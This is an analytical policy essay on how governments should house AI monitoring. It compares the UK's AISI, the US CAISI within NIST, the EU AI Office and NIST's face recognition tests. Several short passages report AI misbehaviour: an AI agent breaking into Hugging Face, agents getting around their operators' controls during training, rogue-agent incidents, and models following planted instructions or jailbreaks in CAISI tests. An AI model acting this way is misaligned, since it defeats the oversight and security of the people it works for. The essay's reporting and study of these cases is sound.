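# Where to House AI Monitoring in Government: Existing Agencies, New Bodies and Networks

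## What government AI monitoring is and the three ways to house it

Government AI monitoring is the work public bodies do to track what AI systems can do and how they affect the economy and people's lives. It includes testing particular models, counting how many firms or hospitals use them, recording harms, and studying which lines of research are moving fastest. Several governments now pay teams to do parts of this work. The US put its team in a measurement agency, the UK in a science ministry, and the EU in a department of the European Commission.

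*Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) defines measurement as gathering information that reduces uncertainty about something, a definition it takes from a book on business decisions. A measurement need not produce an exact number. Monitoring means repeating measurements over time so that officials notice changes and can take them into account when making policy. With inflation, for example, a central bank can do very little with the price of a basket of groceries measured once. If a statistician prices the same basket every month, the bank can see whether price rises are speeding up or slowing down, which it needs to know to set interest rates.

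AI has had many one-off audits but little continuous monitoring. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's Gender Shades project showed that commercial computer vision systems performed unevenly for people of different genders and skin types. IBM updated its system in response. A year later the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, examined more than a hundred facial recognition systems and found significant demographic disparities. Whittlestone and Clark wanted such results to be produced continuously, so that an official could see whether the systems on sale this year are fairer than last year's. Tracking several measures together would be more useful still. If AI for attacking computer systems were improving much faster than AI for defending them, a government that tracked both could move research money early.

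### Why governments are short of this information

AI is harder for governments to monitor than shop prices, which a statistician can collect by walking into a shop, because companies build the AI systems, hold the records of how people use them, and run most of the tests. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) reported that most evaluations of the most advanced models took place inside the leading companies, and that nobody outside could verify the results. Developers also had no clear channel for passing information to government, and competition law and worries about intellectual property made it hard for them to share it with each other.

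The gap has not closed since. In July 2026 an AI agent running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, an American platform for AI developers, in what OpenAI called an unprecedented security incident (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Brando Benifei, who steered the EU's AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had found out from a company blog post (Gao, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, in the Chinese outlet Yicai). Monitoring is meant to catch this kind of event, but the EU depended on the company's decision to publish.

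Governments have traditionally learned about a technology by convening experts. Whittlestone and Clark thought this too ad hoc and too slow for AI, though they allowed that an expert committee is sometimes the best tool, particularly where very little is known or a field has just changed quickly. They argued that a government without continuous monitoring will often not know which committee to convene, or when.

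They were also less pessimistic about secrecy than the British officials would be two years later. They thought AI was not especially hard to study from outside, because researchers posted papers openly, published scores on shared benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or images) and discussed how much computing power their systems used. Researchers had worked on deepfakes and facial recognition for more than a decade before legislators became concerned about them, so a government that had been reading the literature could have seen them coming. Much of what a government may want to know can still be learned from public sources. This is least true of the newest models from a few companies, which have since received most of the official attention.

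### The 2021 proposal

Jess Whittlestone, then at the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Jack Clark, who worked at the AI developer Anthropic, proposed that governments build their own capacity to measure and monitor AI. They gave three reasons for keeping the core of that work in-house.

There are three arguments for governments doing their own AI monitoring. First, when officials set the objectives and those doing the measuring work closely with policymakers, the results are more likely to answer questions that people in government have asked. Second, a public body that runs its own tests acquires staff who understand advanced technology. They can advise other departments and discuss the technology competently with industry and universities. Third, a government that owns its datasets and search tools can use them for new questions without going back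 to a contractor.

These three reasons were expectations, because Whittlestone and Clark could point to NIST's work on faces but no government had yet built a body of the kind they described. Of the three, fit depends most on where the body is housed, since a team inside government can still be far from the people who make decisions. Reusable datasets are worth about as much in one public body as in another, provided that others can access them. Skills are also fairly portable, and Whittlestone and Clark accepted that government could build them through organisations on its edge, such as the UK's National Physical Laboratory or MITRE in the US.

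Whittlestone and Clark expected successful in-house monitoring to be a hybrid. Government would choose the questions and keep the core infrastructure, while universities, companies and other outside groups would do part of the work under grants or contracts, especially where it required deeper technical expertise. They warned that if governments stayed out, the private sector would fund its own measurement schemes, which would serve narrow commercial interests.

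On how to organise all this they wrote very little. A short passage near the end, after some suggested pilot projects and a warning about measurement bodies that lose touch with policy, names three options:

- The minimal one is to find teams in existing agencies that already do similar work, and fund them to do more.
- The ambitious one is to set up an entirely new team, or even a new department.
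- The mixed one is a network that draws on different parts of government and academia, with a central team to coordinate the work and put the results together.

Whittlestone and Clark left the choice open. They wrote that the details would depend on each country's institutions, and that they intended to talk to policymakers before recommending anything more specific.

That was reasonable in 2021, but it leaves a government with most of the decision still to make. The ambitious option could mean either a new unit or a separate agency, which are very different in law. A new unit is a team that remains legally part of a ministry, so the minister can reorganise or close it much like any other team. A separate agency has its own legal existence, head and budget, and is outside any ministry's line management. In the minimal option, the host agency is the existing body that takes in the team, and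 in the mixed option, the hub is the central team.

### What governments have built since

The UK moved first, and the US and the EU followed within months.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The government founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. AISI says it has more than 100 technical staff, who test leading models before and after release, and that it informs policymakers in the UK and allied governments about emerging risks.

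The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, makes voluntary agreements with AI developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and was renamed CAISI in June 2025. By October 2026, its official NIST page was titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

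The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models, the versatile models behind chatbots and many other products, under the EU's AI Act. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents from companies, get access to their models to evaluate them, order companies to reduce risks, and fine them up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

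Other countries followed, mostly by building on existing bodies. According to the Centre for Future Generations' *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, Japan placed its institute in its Information-technology Promotion Agency, Singapore gave the job to a research centre that dated from 2022, and France divided it between a computer science institute and a metrology laboratory. China has an AI Safety Network that may play a similar role, according to Ziosi, Dennis and colleagues' *AISIs' Roles in Domestic and International Governance* (2024). Many of the national institutes also belong to what is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It links the institutes of different countries, unlike the network that Whittlestone and Clark had in mind, which links ministries and universities within one country.

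These bodies have gone well past the 2021 proposal in the access they get to AI companies' work. Whittlestone and Clark assumed that governments would examine commercially available systems, and a footnote ruled out seeking more access than a standard customer could expect, though they left some room for companies to share confidential warnings about security threats. Today's institutes often test models before developers release them. AISI has early access to leading models and what it describes as privileged access to companies' development approaches.

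A government can test a released model by buying a subscription, and the company can't easily exclude it while selling to everyone else. To test an unreleased model, the government needs either the company's consent, which can be withdrawn, or a law that compels access. This takes more effort to arrange, but finding a dangerous capability before launch gives someone a chance to address it before the public has access. Testing as a customer is still useful because it examines the product the public actually uses, and a country with no leverage over the big developers can start immediately.

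### Location, powers and workforce

Debates about housing AI monitoring tend to treat three choices as one: where the body sits, what powers it has, and who does the technical work. A government can make each choice more or less separately, and many bad arguments come from assuming that it has to make them together.

A monitoring body can have enforcement powers without being a separate agency, though many regulators are separate. The European Commission (2024) established the AI Office within an existing department, the Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology, and made it subject to that department's annual management plan. AISI is similarly a team within a larger policy department, but its founders stated that it was not a regulator and would hold no responsibility for decisions to release a model. The AI Office can fine a company because the AI Act gives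 it that power. A separate agency also has no power to compel anyone unless the legislature grants it.

Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026, less than a month after its powers took effect. One set of requests covered the safety and security of models, and its recipients included developers of some of the world's most advanced models. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published the detailed summaries of their training data required by law and had stayed out of informal talks with the Office. A body relying on voluntary access, which a company grants by agreement and can withdraw, could have asked the same questions but could not have fined a company for a misleading answer.

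Workforce is another separate matter. In October 2026 the company Scale AI released DualChem, a chemistry test developed with CAISI. Its 600 questions, curated by experts and reviewed by PhD-level evaluators, measure how far a model would help someone with chemistry that could serve beneficial or harmful purposes. Scale tested about 30 frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models). On average they answered roughly half the questions accurately, and they mostly kept answering even when they had recognised a question as potentially dangerous, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. CAISI sits in a government agency, but a private company did much of the technical work on this test. That is fairly close to the hybrid of 2021, though whether government keeps control depends on who chose the questions and who holds the data. AISI does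 more of the work itself, while also awarding more than £15 million in research grants. The AI Office has its own technology specialists and can also call on a panel of 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

Mixing up the three choices also makes it harder to tell which arrangement works. In 2024, the Centre for Future Generations suggested that institutes governments had built from scratch moved faster than those made out of existing bodies. In its best example, the British body had published a progress report and recruited well-known researchers within 81 days, while the EU's AI Office still had no chief scientist or head of its AI safety unit more than 104 days after its launch. But the AI Office also had a law to enforce and a much broader remit, and either could explain the slow hiring.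 The Centre also counted the US institute as built from scratch, although it was part of NIST, a long-established agency. Singapore reused an existing centre, just as the EU reused existing structures, yet it had already tested a frontier model by trying to make it misbehave.

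## Working out what has to be measured, and for whom

Before drawing an organisation chart, a government should list the decisions it expects to make about AI and what it would need to know for each. These decisions vary in how quickly they come and who has to make them. *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, in The Straits Times, reported that on 22 October 2026 governments and companies around the world shut down websites because AI models had uncovered critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. An official deciding whether to take a tax website offline needs an answer within hours, from someone who understands the flaw and knows which models can exploit it. A labour ministry deciding how many retraining places to fund can wait months for its figures, and wants them from people who can run a good survey. There is no strong reason to expect one team to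 be good at both.

Most of the information that governments want comes from three jobs:

- Model testing means examining frontier models to find out what they can do and whether their safeguards work.
- Harm tracking means following AI systems already in use, and recording incidents and damage.
- Trend tracking means collecting figures on research, computing power, adoption and jobs.

Whittlestone and Clark had only two categories, deployed systems and new capabilities, and they mostly discussed research trends under the second. Governments now do enough testing of unreleased models for it to count as a separate job.

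| | Model testing | Harm tracking | Trend tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data source | The models, and developers' own test results | Inspections, incident reports, complaints, tests of products on sale | Surveys, company accounts, trade data, research papers |
| Skills | Machine learning, cybersecurity, biology, chemistry | Knowledge of the sector, auditing, investigation | Statistics, survey design, economics |
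| Need for secrecy | High | Moderate: case files are private, findings mostly public | Low, apart from individual firms' answers |
| Frequency | Before and after each major release | Continuous, with fast alerts | Monthly to yearly |
| Main user | Security officials, ministers | Regulators, the ministry for the sector | Finance, labour and science ministries |
| Body best equipped | Specialist technical evaluators | Sector regulators | Statistical offices |

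### Which bodies suit which job

Model testing suits a specialist technical team, because few regulators or statistical offices employ people who can put a frontier model through a hacking test and interpret the result. It also involves a lot of secrecy. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, used non-public information to judge how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic could redact that information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and tell readers when a finding depended on redacted material. A government tester will often be in the same position, so it needs secure computers and staff whom companies trust with trade secrets,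 and the public will have to accept some of its findings without seeing all the evidence.

Sector regulators are well suited to tracking harms because they already know the firms and how people use their products. *Keeping an eye on AI* (2023), the Ada Lovelace Institute's British study of how central government could monitor AI, uses the example of software for medical diagnosis. Britain's medicines and devices regulator and its care inspectorate already deal with the suppliers of diagnostic devices, so they can judge the effects of a new AI tool in a hospital. But regulators depend on firms to report problems, and firms under-report when they fear penalties or bad publicity.

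The exception is a general-purpose model used in hundreds of products. If the health, finance and education regulators each tested it, they would repeat one another's work and send the developer overlapping demands. The Institute suggested a central body that would deal with developers directly and collect regulators' concerns about products built on the same model. On this view, a government should test the model once, centrally, and leave health and finance regulators to monitor its effects in hospitals and banks.

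Tracking trends suits a statistical office, at least for jobs and AI adoption. By 2023 many reports had predicted how AI would affect employment, and the Institute thought that government and the UK's Office for National Statistics were best placed to check whether the predictions were coming true. The choice is less clear for computing power. The Institute proposed compiling figures from financial reports, import duties, export controls and companies' voluntary disclosures, which is work that suits statisticians. But the figures might be most useful to people who test models, because a very large training run is an early sign that a powerful model is coming. The Institute warned that this sign could become less reliable if developers learned to get the same capabilities from less computing power.

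### The 2021 pilot projects and the named user

Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to begin with small pilot projects to keep a measurement body's work connected to policy. Each pilot would address a clear policy need and have identified people in government who wanted the result. The pilots would also show how findings are shared between departments, build up staff and tools, and give the team results to cite when it asked for more money.

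They suggested eight pilots, each paired with a policy problem. They did not say which office should receive the results, since that varies by country, so the last column here gives plausible candidates.

| Policy problem | Pilot project | Plausible user |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful bias in models | Survey AI datasets for whom they leave out, and fund data to fill the gaps | Equality regulator |
| National competitiveness | Analyse research papers and technical results to see where the country leads or lags | Science ministry |
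| Progress in areas that matter to policy | Hold competitions, for example to find weaknesses in vision systems | Security agency |
| Faster commercial use | Fund better ways of assessing commercially important systems | Industry ministry |
| Changes in the work people do | Track the use of AI for particular economic tasks | Labour ministry |
| Awareness of harm | Record concrete cases of harm nationally | Sector regulators |
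| Differences between sectors | Count deployed systems in each sector | Finance ministry |
| Whom to regulate | Track who controls talent, computing power and data | Competition authority |

Most of these are trend tracking, and none involves an unreleased model. The competitions come closest to model testing, and they can be useful even when they show little progress. From 2015 to 2017, Amazon ran a yearly contest in which robots picked items and stowed them on shelves. It then dropped the contest, and Whittlestone and Clark understood that progress had been slower than the company hoped. A labour ministry would have found this useful to know, because slower progress meant more time to prepare for the loss of warehouse jobs.

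Identifying who will use a measurement is harder than naming a problem to study. A team could work for years on a plausible policy need, such as "understanding deployment by sector", without any official waiting for the answer. A reasonable check is to ask the proposed user what they would do differently if the number came out high or low. If they can't say, the project probably isn't ready.

Whittlestone returned to this in 2023 with Mulani. Their paper, *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*, proposed that leading AI companies voluntarily report test results and computing power to the Office for Artificial Intelligence, then the UK government's AI policy unit. This time they named who would receive the findings. Standards bodies would use them to write technical benchmarks, regulators to draft guidelines, and security and scientific advisers to plan for misuse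 and accidents. The team would have one policy manager and two subject experts, far fewer people than AISI, which runs its own tests, but it would mainly have read companies' results.

### Gaps that only central government could fill

The Ada Lovelace Institute's study, published in July 2023, a few months before AISI existed, reviewed public monitoring projects and found most of them useful but limited. The two best-known annual reports, one from venture capitalists and one from Stanford University, could be out of date for much of the year. The research group Epoch kept a database of more than 500 AI models, but could include only what developers had published or its staff could estimate. The AI Incident Database, a non-profit's collection of failures, relied on news stories and user reports, so it probably caught spectacular failures more often than small, everyday ones. Several projects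 depended on volunteers or on small organisations that might not last.

The Institute concluded that central government was well placed to fill three gaps:

- It could require developers to report facts such as computing power and the size and origin of training data in a standard form.
- It could receive commercially sensitive information, because companies might trust it as an intermediary and because the legislature could compel them if they did not.
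- It could work with other governments to compare countries.

The case for acting was fairly strong then, because OpenAI had just released GPT-4 without disclosing the model's size, training data or computing power. A government with the legal authority could demand those figures from a company in its jurisdiction, whereas Epoch could only guess at them.

The Institute wanted three pilots to start immediately: a national record of AI harms and failures, regular figures on the use of computing power, and advance notice from companies planning large training runs.

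Progress since then has been uneven. On sensitive information, governments have gone further than the study proposed, since AISI now tests leading models before release. On standard disclosure, EU law requires companies to publish summaries of their training data, though some have not complied. Progress has been slowest on harm records. The study cited a survey of 51 experts from AI companies, universities and campaign groups, in which 96 percent agreed that leading developers should report safety incidents and near misses to the state. More than three years later, the British government was still examining how organisations could identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). Part of the reason may be that reporting a near miss embarrasses the firm, and a voluntary scheme gives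 it very little in return.

### How often to measure

Governments tend to report yearly out of habit, which is much too slow for some AI measures. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November 2026 update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), found that the length of task AI can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. METR measures length by the time a skilled person would need, counts a model as able to complete tasks of a given length if it succeeds half the time, and uses mostly software tasks.

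If a quantity doubles every *d* months, then over *t* months it grows by a factor of 2^(t/d). With *d* at 3.6:

- between yearly reports, it grows by 2^(12/3.6), or about 10 times;
- between quarterly reports, it grows by 2^(3/3.6), or about 1.8 times;
- between monthly reports, it grows by 2^(1/3.6), or about 1.2 times.

A minister who reads the yearly report just before the next one appears is therefore relying on a figure about ten times too low. Quarterly reporting cuts the error to less than a factor of two, which is tolerable for most purposes.

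The doubling time seems fairly reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time moved by less than 10 percent in every variation. Even a full 10 percent either way would put yearly growth between about 8-fold and 13-fold. The task lengths are less certain, since a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A constant error matters less for monitoring, because it largely cancels out when an official compares one quarter with the next.

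This calculation applies only to METR's measure. AI's performance on real work looks different. METR reported that public models had reached up to 27 hours on its newer tasks with checkable answers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that agents inside the company completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Two to four hours is roughly a tenth of METR's figure, though the tasks and models differ. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used this kind of company data to argue that benchmarks overstate both how long a task AI can handle and how fast that length is growing. He may be right about real work, and a government should want both the benchmark series and the company series.

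Adoption and harm each change at their own pace. A hospital buys software on its own timetable, whatever the newest model can do. A statistical office that surveyed firms every month might annoy them and record mostly noise, so it should set the interval between surveys by how fast its past figures have changed. Reports of harm can't wait for a scheduled survey. European data protection law gives firms 72 hours to report a data breach, and serious AI incidents probably need a similar deadline.

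### How the UK divides the work

Governments already split these jobs among several bodies, as Britain did in its Budget of 28 October 2026. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) set out most of the Budget's AI funding four days earlier. AISI, which tests models, gets an extra £120 million. Work on how AI will reshape jobs and industry gets £10 million a year. The AI Economics Institute, a government-backed body that studies productivity, growth, jobs and living standards, gets an additional £23 million over three years, which may overlap with the £10 million a year.

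A new AI Biosecurity Lab gets £100 million. HM Treasury gave it the task of using AI to detect and track biological threats. Testing whether a chatbot could help someone make a dangerous pathogen is a separate job for model testers. The trade association techUK welcomed the separate body in its *Budget Bytes* (2026), on the grounds that AI biosecurity is a very specific field that needs its own specialists.

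The Budget also included £40 million for another body, the National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond to incidents with rogue AI agents (systems that carry out complex tasks with little supervision), according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). Two weeks earlier, the Cabinet Office had announced that AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre were already working out how to respond to such incidents, so someone will have to decide which body leads.

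Overall, the division of work matches skills quite well, with economists studying jobs and engineers studying models, but harm tracking is the least well covered. A unit that monitors rogue AI agents will not notice a recruitment tool that rejects older applicants, and neither HM Treasury's announcement nor techUK's summary listed funding for a general record of harms like the one the Ada Lovelace Institute wanted in 2023.

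### Common mistakes

A monitoring body can easily make the mistake of measuring whatever is easiest to measure. Benchmark scores are easy to collect, but the European Commission's AI monitoring project found that they did not, by themselves, give policymakers an appropriate way to judge what AI systems can do. The Ada Lovelace Institute listed several reasons, including that a model can score well because the test questions were in its training data, and that most benchmarks cover accuracy while few cover bias or effects on society. A partial fix is to track an easy test alongside a harder one. Whittlestone and Clark gave the example of ImageNet, a standard set of pictures for testing image recognition, which has variants made up of confusing photographs or of cartoons and sculptures. If scores rise on the standard pictures but stall on the variants, the systems are improving without becoming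 much more reliable.

Figures from real use can mislead in the same way. HM Treasury reported that AI helps to analyse more than 210,000 chest X-rays a month in the National Health Service, about a third of the total, and that the average wait for a follow-up scan has fallen from 6.3 to 5.6 days. These figures are useful, and hospitals record waiting times anyway. A regulator deciding whether the software should stay in use would also need to know how many cancers it misses and how many healthy people it sends for scans. To find out, someone has to follow patients for months and check their eventual diagnoses.

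The other mistake is to give all three jobs to one body that lacks the skills for them. Regulators tend to underestimate unfamiliar work. The Ada Lovelace Institute cited a survey of financial regulators who had set up sandboxes, schemes in which firms try out new products under supervision. Almost two thirds of those interviewed said they had significantly underestimated the resources required. A team of model testers asked for job statistics would have to build a survey operation from nothing. Under pressure to publish, it would probably infer job losses from the test scores it already had, but a model that can do an accountant's tasks in a test may not have replaced any accountants. One body can do all three jobs if it hires engineers, investigators and statisticians, and funds each group separately.

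## Funding a team inside an existing agency

The quickest way to start any of these jobs is usually to fund an agency that already does something similar. The agency can sign contracts, pay people and buy computers from the first day, while a new organisation might spend much of its first year learning how. But the team also takes on the agency's mission, pay scale and place in government, which are hard to change later.

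The US has done this twice at NIST, which has tested face recognition software for more than twenty years and has hosted CAISI since 2024. The face recognition programme shows that the arrangement can work well. CAISI has had more difficulty, much of it because it is housed at NIST.

### What a team inherits

A team inside an established agency can use the legal authority that the agency already has. CAISI and Scale AI built the DualChem chemistry test under a cooperative research and development agreement, a standard contract that lets American agencies and private organisations do research together. CAISI's parent agency, NIST, could already sign these agreements, so the project didn't need a new law. Scale's head of policy told FedScoop that the government chose to focus on chemistry, which suggests that CAISI kept some control over the work. Having this authority doesn't make the research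 quick, however. The partnership dates from February 2025, and its first test appeared 20 months later.

A team can also build on its host agency's earlier work. In October 2026 CAISI and two American security agencies issued ten voluntary practices for developers whose AI agents get around their operators' controls during training or testing. The practices range from preparing for such an incident to reporting it to government. Executive Gov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that CAISI could build on a framework that NIST, its host agency, already had for handling computer security incidents.

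A team inside an existing agency also gets contacts with industry. A consortium of about 200 companies, universities and other organisations started alongside the American institute in 2024 and grew to about 280 members. Its size doesn't show how much work it does, though. According to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*, NIST had not publicly shared records of the group's meetings, goals or accomplishments by May 2026.

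A team inside an existing agency also inherits disadvantages. It pays government salaries while competing with AI companies for the same people. Its money is often part of the host agency's budget, and a director may be tempted to spend it on something else. Its head reports to officials with other priorities. CAISI, for example, sits under NIST's director, who is also an under secretary of commerce and reports to the Secretary of Commerce. Pay seems to have hurt CAISI less than one might expect. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a July 2026 article in the AI policy publication Transformer, reported that many people rate CAISI's technical staff among the strongest in Washington.

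The host agency's mission probably matters most. NIST's mission is to promote American innovation and competitiveness through better measurement. In August 2026, NIST joined a national programme to speed up science with AI, and one of its projects aims to increase drone production capacity tenfold in two years. CAISI therefore shares a director with staff whose job is to speed up AI adoption.

### How NIST tests face recognition

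A government could copy much of NIST's procedure for face recognition. Entry is free and open to developers anywhere in the world. For a recent test on video, described in NIST's *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024*, it worked like this:

1. The developer signs a participation agreement.
2. It wraps its software in an interface that NIST has published, so that every program takes in images and returns answers in the same form.
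3. It runs the software through NIST's validation package, which produces a file ready for submission.
4. It encrypts the file and sends NIST a link.
5. NIST runs the software on images that it holds.

NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)* (2021), the contract for one part of the programme, ruled out anonymous entries and committed NIST to publishing results under each developer's name, so developers couldn't hide a bad result.

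The programme's best-known product is its study of demographic differences, *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019). The study ran 189 mostly commercial algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. The images came from four government collections: American police mugshots, applications for immigration benefits, visa applications and border crossings. A university probably could not have assembled these collections, and a new agency would have had to negotiate for access to them.

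The algorithms did two kinds of task. In one-to-one verification, the software checks whether two photographs show the same person, as when a phone unlocks. In one-to-many identification, it searches a database for a face. Either way, it gives each pair of photographs a similarity score and declares a match if the score reaches a threshold *t*. For one-to-one checks, the two error rates are:

- false positive rate = share of pairs showing different people that score *t* or more;
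- false negative rate = share of pairs showing the same person that score below *t*.

Raising the threshold *t* reduces false positives and increases false negatives. Nearly all real systems use the same threshold for everyone, so if pairs of strangers from one group tend to score higher than pairs from other groups, that group gets more false matches. Many academic studies had missed this because they held the false positive rate constant and compared only false negatives.

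Grother and colleagues found that false positive rates often varied between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. With a hundredfold difference, a system that wrongly matches one pair in 100,000 in one group wrongly matches one in 1,000 in another. With the immigration application photographs, the rates were highest for West African, East African and East Asian people and lowest for Eastern Europeans. Several algorithms developed in China had low rates for East Asian faces, which suggests that the gaps depend partly on choices developers make, perhaps about training photographs. Women had more false positives than men, and children and the elderly had more than middle-aged adults.

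False negative rates usually varied by a factor of less than three, and the pattern changed with photo quality. In the carefully lit mugshots, black and white Americans had the lowest rates. In the lower-quality border photographs, people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had higher rates.

The consequences of an error depend on how the system is used. A false negative at a phone's lock screen means the owner has to try again, while a false positive in a search for visa fraud can lead to a false accusation or deportation. Grother and colleagues therefore advised anyone running such a system to know their algorithm and preferably to test it on their own images. They published more than 1,200 pages of charts with results for each algorithm.

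Vendors read the findings differently from critics of the technology. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* stressed that the most accurate products showed "undetectable" differences between groups. The study did find no detectable gap in false positives for some highly accurate one-to-many algorithms, but it found gaps in most algorithms. The association nonetheless called NIST's programme the world's most respected evaluator of the technology. It's a good sign for a testing body when an industry disputes what the results mean but accepts the numbers.

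Developers choose whether to take part in the programme, and they may submit a prototype that differs from the product a police force buys. Outside researchers can fill some of this gap by auditing commercial products, and NIST has made that easier. Whittlestone and Clark noted that Gender Shades, one such audit, built on a dataset and method that NIST had developed earlier.

The tests have also become more frequent. NIST used to run them every two to four years. Companies asked for more frequent tests as the technology improved, and from 2017 they could submit algorithms at any time, according to Route Fifty's *How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches* (2018). NIST has since split the programme in two. One half tests whether software can identify people, and the other tests software that analyses images in other ways. In the main tracks, a developer can submit once every four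 months. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reported new results in March 2026, two months after the previous set, with algorithms from two first-time entrants and half a dozen returning developers. This is the continuous monitoring that Whittlestone and Clark wanted in 2021, at least for accuracy.

### CAISI's remit and output

The Biden administration created CAISI as the US AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as CAISI in June 2025. The department complained that national security had been used as a cover for "censorship and regulations" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators, according to ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*. Lutnick could remake the institute without Congress because no law fixed its tasks. Its name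 changed again in 2026, after an executive order told agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" in official communications.

Most of CAISI's tasks would suit any measurement agency. It helps industry write voluntary standards and develops testing methods with the defence, energy and homeland security departments. It also compares American models with those of adversaries, and checks foreign models for back doors and other covert behaviour. But NIST also gives it the trade negotiator's jobs of representing US interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology and helping to secure American dominance of international standards.

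CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some on unreleased models, according to *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026). Only a small part of this work is public, and most of what is public is about Chinese models.

In September 2025 CAISI compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that the best American model solved over 20 percent more of the software engineering and hacking tasks. CAISI also planted malicious instructions in material given to AI agents. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow these instructions than agents built on the American frontier models. When testers used a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to bypass a model's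 safeguards, the DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

Later evaluations placed Chinese models on a common scale of capability that combines many tests. A gap of *d* points multiplies the odds of solving a task by 10^(d/400). A model that solves half the tasks has odds of 1 to 1, so a model 400 points above it has odds of 10 to 1 and solves about 91 percent. CAISI can also use the scale to express a gap in capability as a lag in time. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the Chinese model, released in June 2026, was level with an OpenAI model from the previous December, a lag of about six months. In hacking, it matched an Anthropic model only four months older.

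CAISI also works with its British counterpart. In July 2026 the two institutes tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the attack in one attempt out of ten. The institutes took this as evidence that it could attack small, weakly defended business networks on its own once someone had given it a way in.

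NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes weaknesses in the test. The simulated network had no active defenders, Kimi K3's overall hacking score came from a single benchmark with 41 tasks, and the way the model was hosted limited which tests the institutes could run. NIST's face recognition team rarely has this last problem because developers give it their software.

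### Whether companies' trust carries over

The main argument for a measurement agency is that it has no enforcement role. A company that shows a regulator a dangerous flaw may be giving it evidence for a fine, while NIST can only publish test results. Ninety-nine developers let NIST test their algorithms for the 2019 study, knowing that the results would name them. AI companies have gone further with CAISI, often supplying models with safeguards reduced or removed.

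If the phrase were a vendor's, I would expect this trust to be real but narrower than it looks, because face recognition companies get something valuable in return.

A good NIST score helps a face recognition vendor sell its product, so the vendor has a reason to submit it for testing. A frontier developer with hundreds of millions of users gains much less from a government score. NIST also took about two decades to build its reputation in face recognition, and a new team can rely on only some of it.

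A team can also lack enforcement powers without being in a measurement agency, as AISI does inside a British ministry. The argument therefore supports separating testers from enforcers more than it supports choosing NIST in particular. The lack of enforcement powers that helps a tester earn companies' trust also lets them ignore it. Transformer pointed out that no federal official or AI company has any legal duty to listen to CAISI.

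### Whether a growth mission distorts the findings

The Commerce Department's primary mission is to create the conditions for economic growth, and Transformer reported that some lawmakers had considered moving CAISI to another department partly for this reason. A finding that an American model is dangerous could delay a product the department wants sold abroad, while a poor result for a foreign model can help the department promote American ones. Lutnick used the announcement of the DeepSeek evaluation this way, declaring that American AI "dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted".

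Some outsiders now discount CAISI's results. In May 2026 it reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models and that the gap was widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggested that CAISI probably had a political agenda, and cited an independent index on which the gap had stayed fairly steady.

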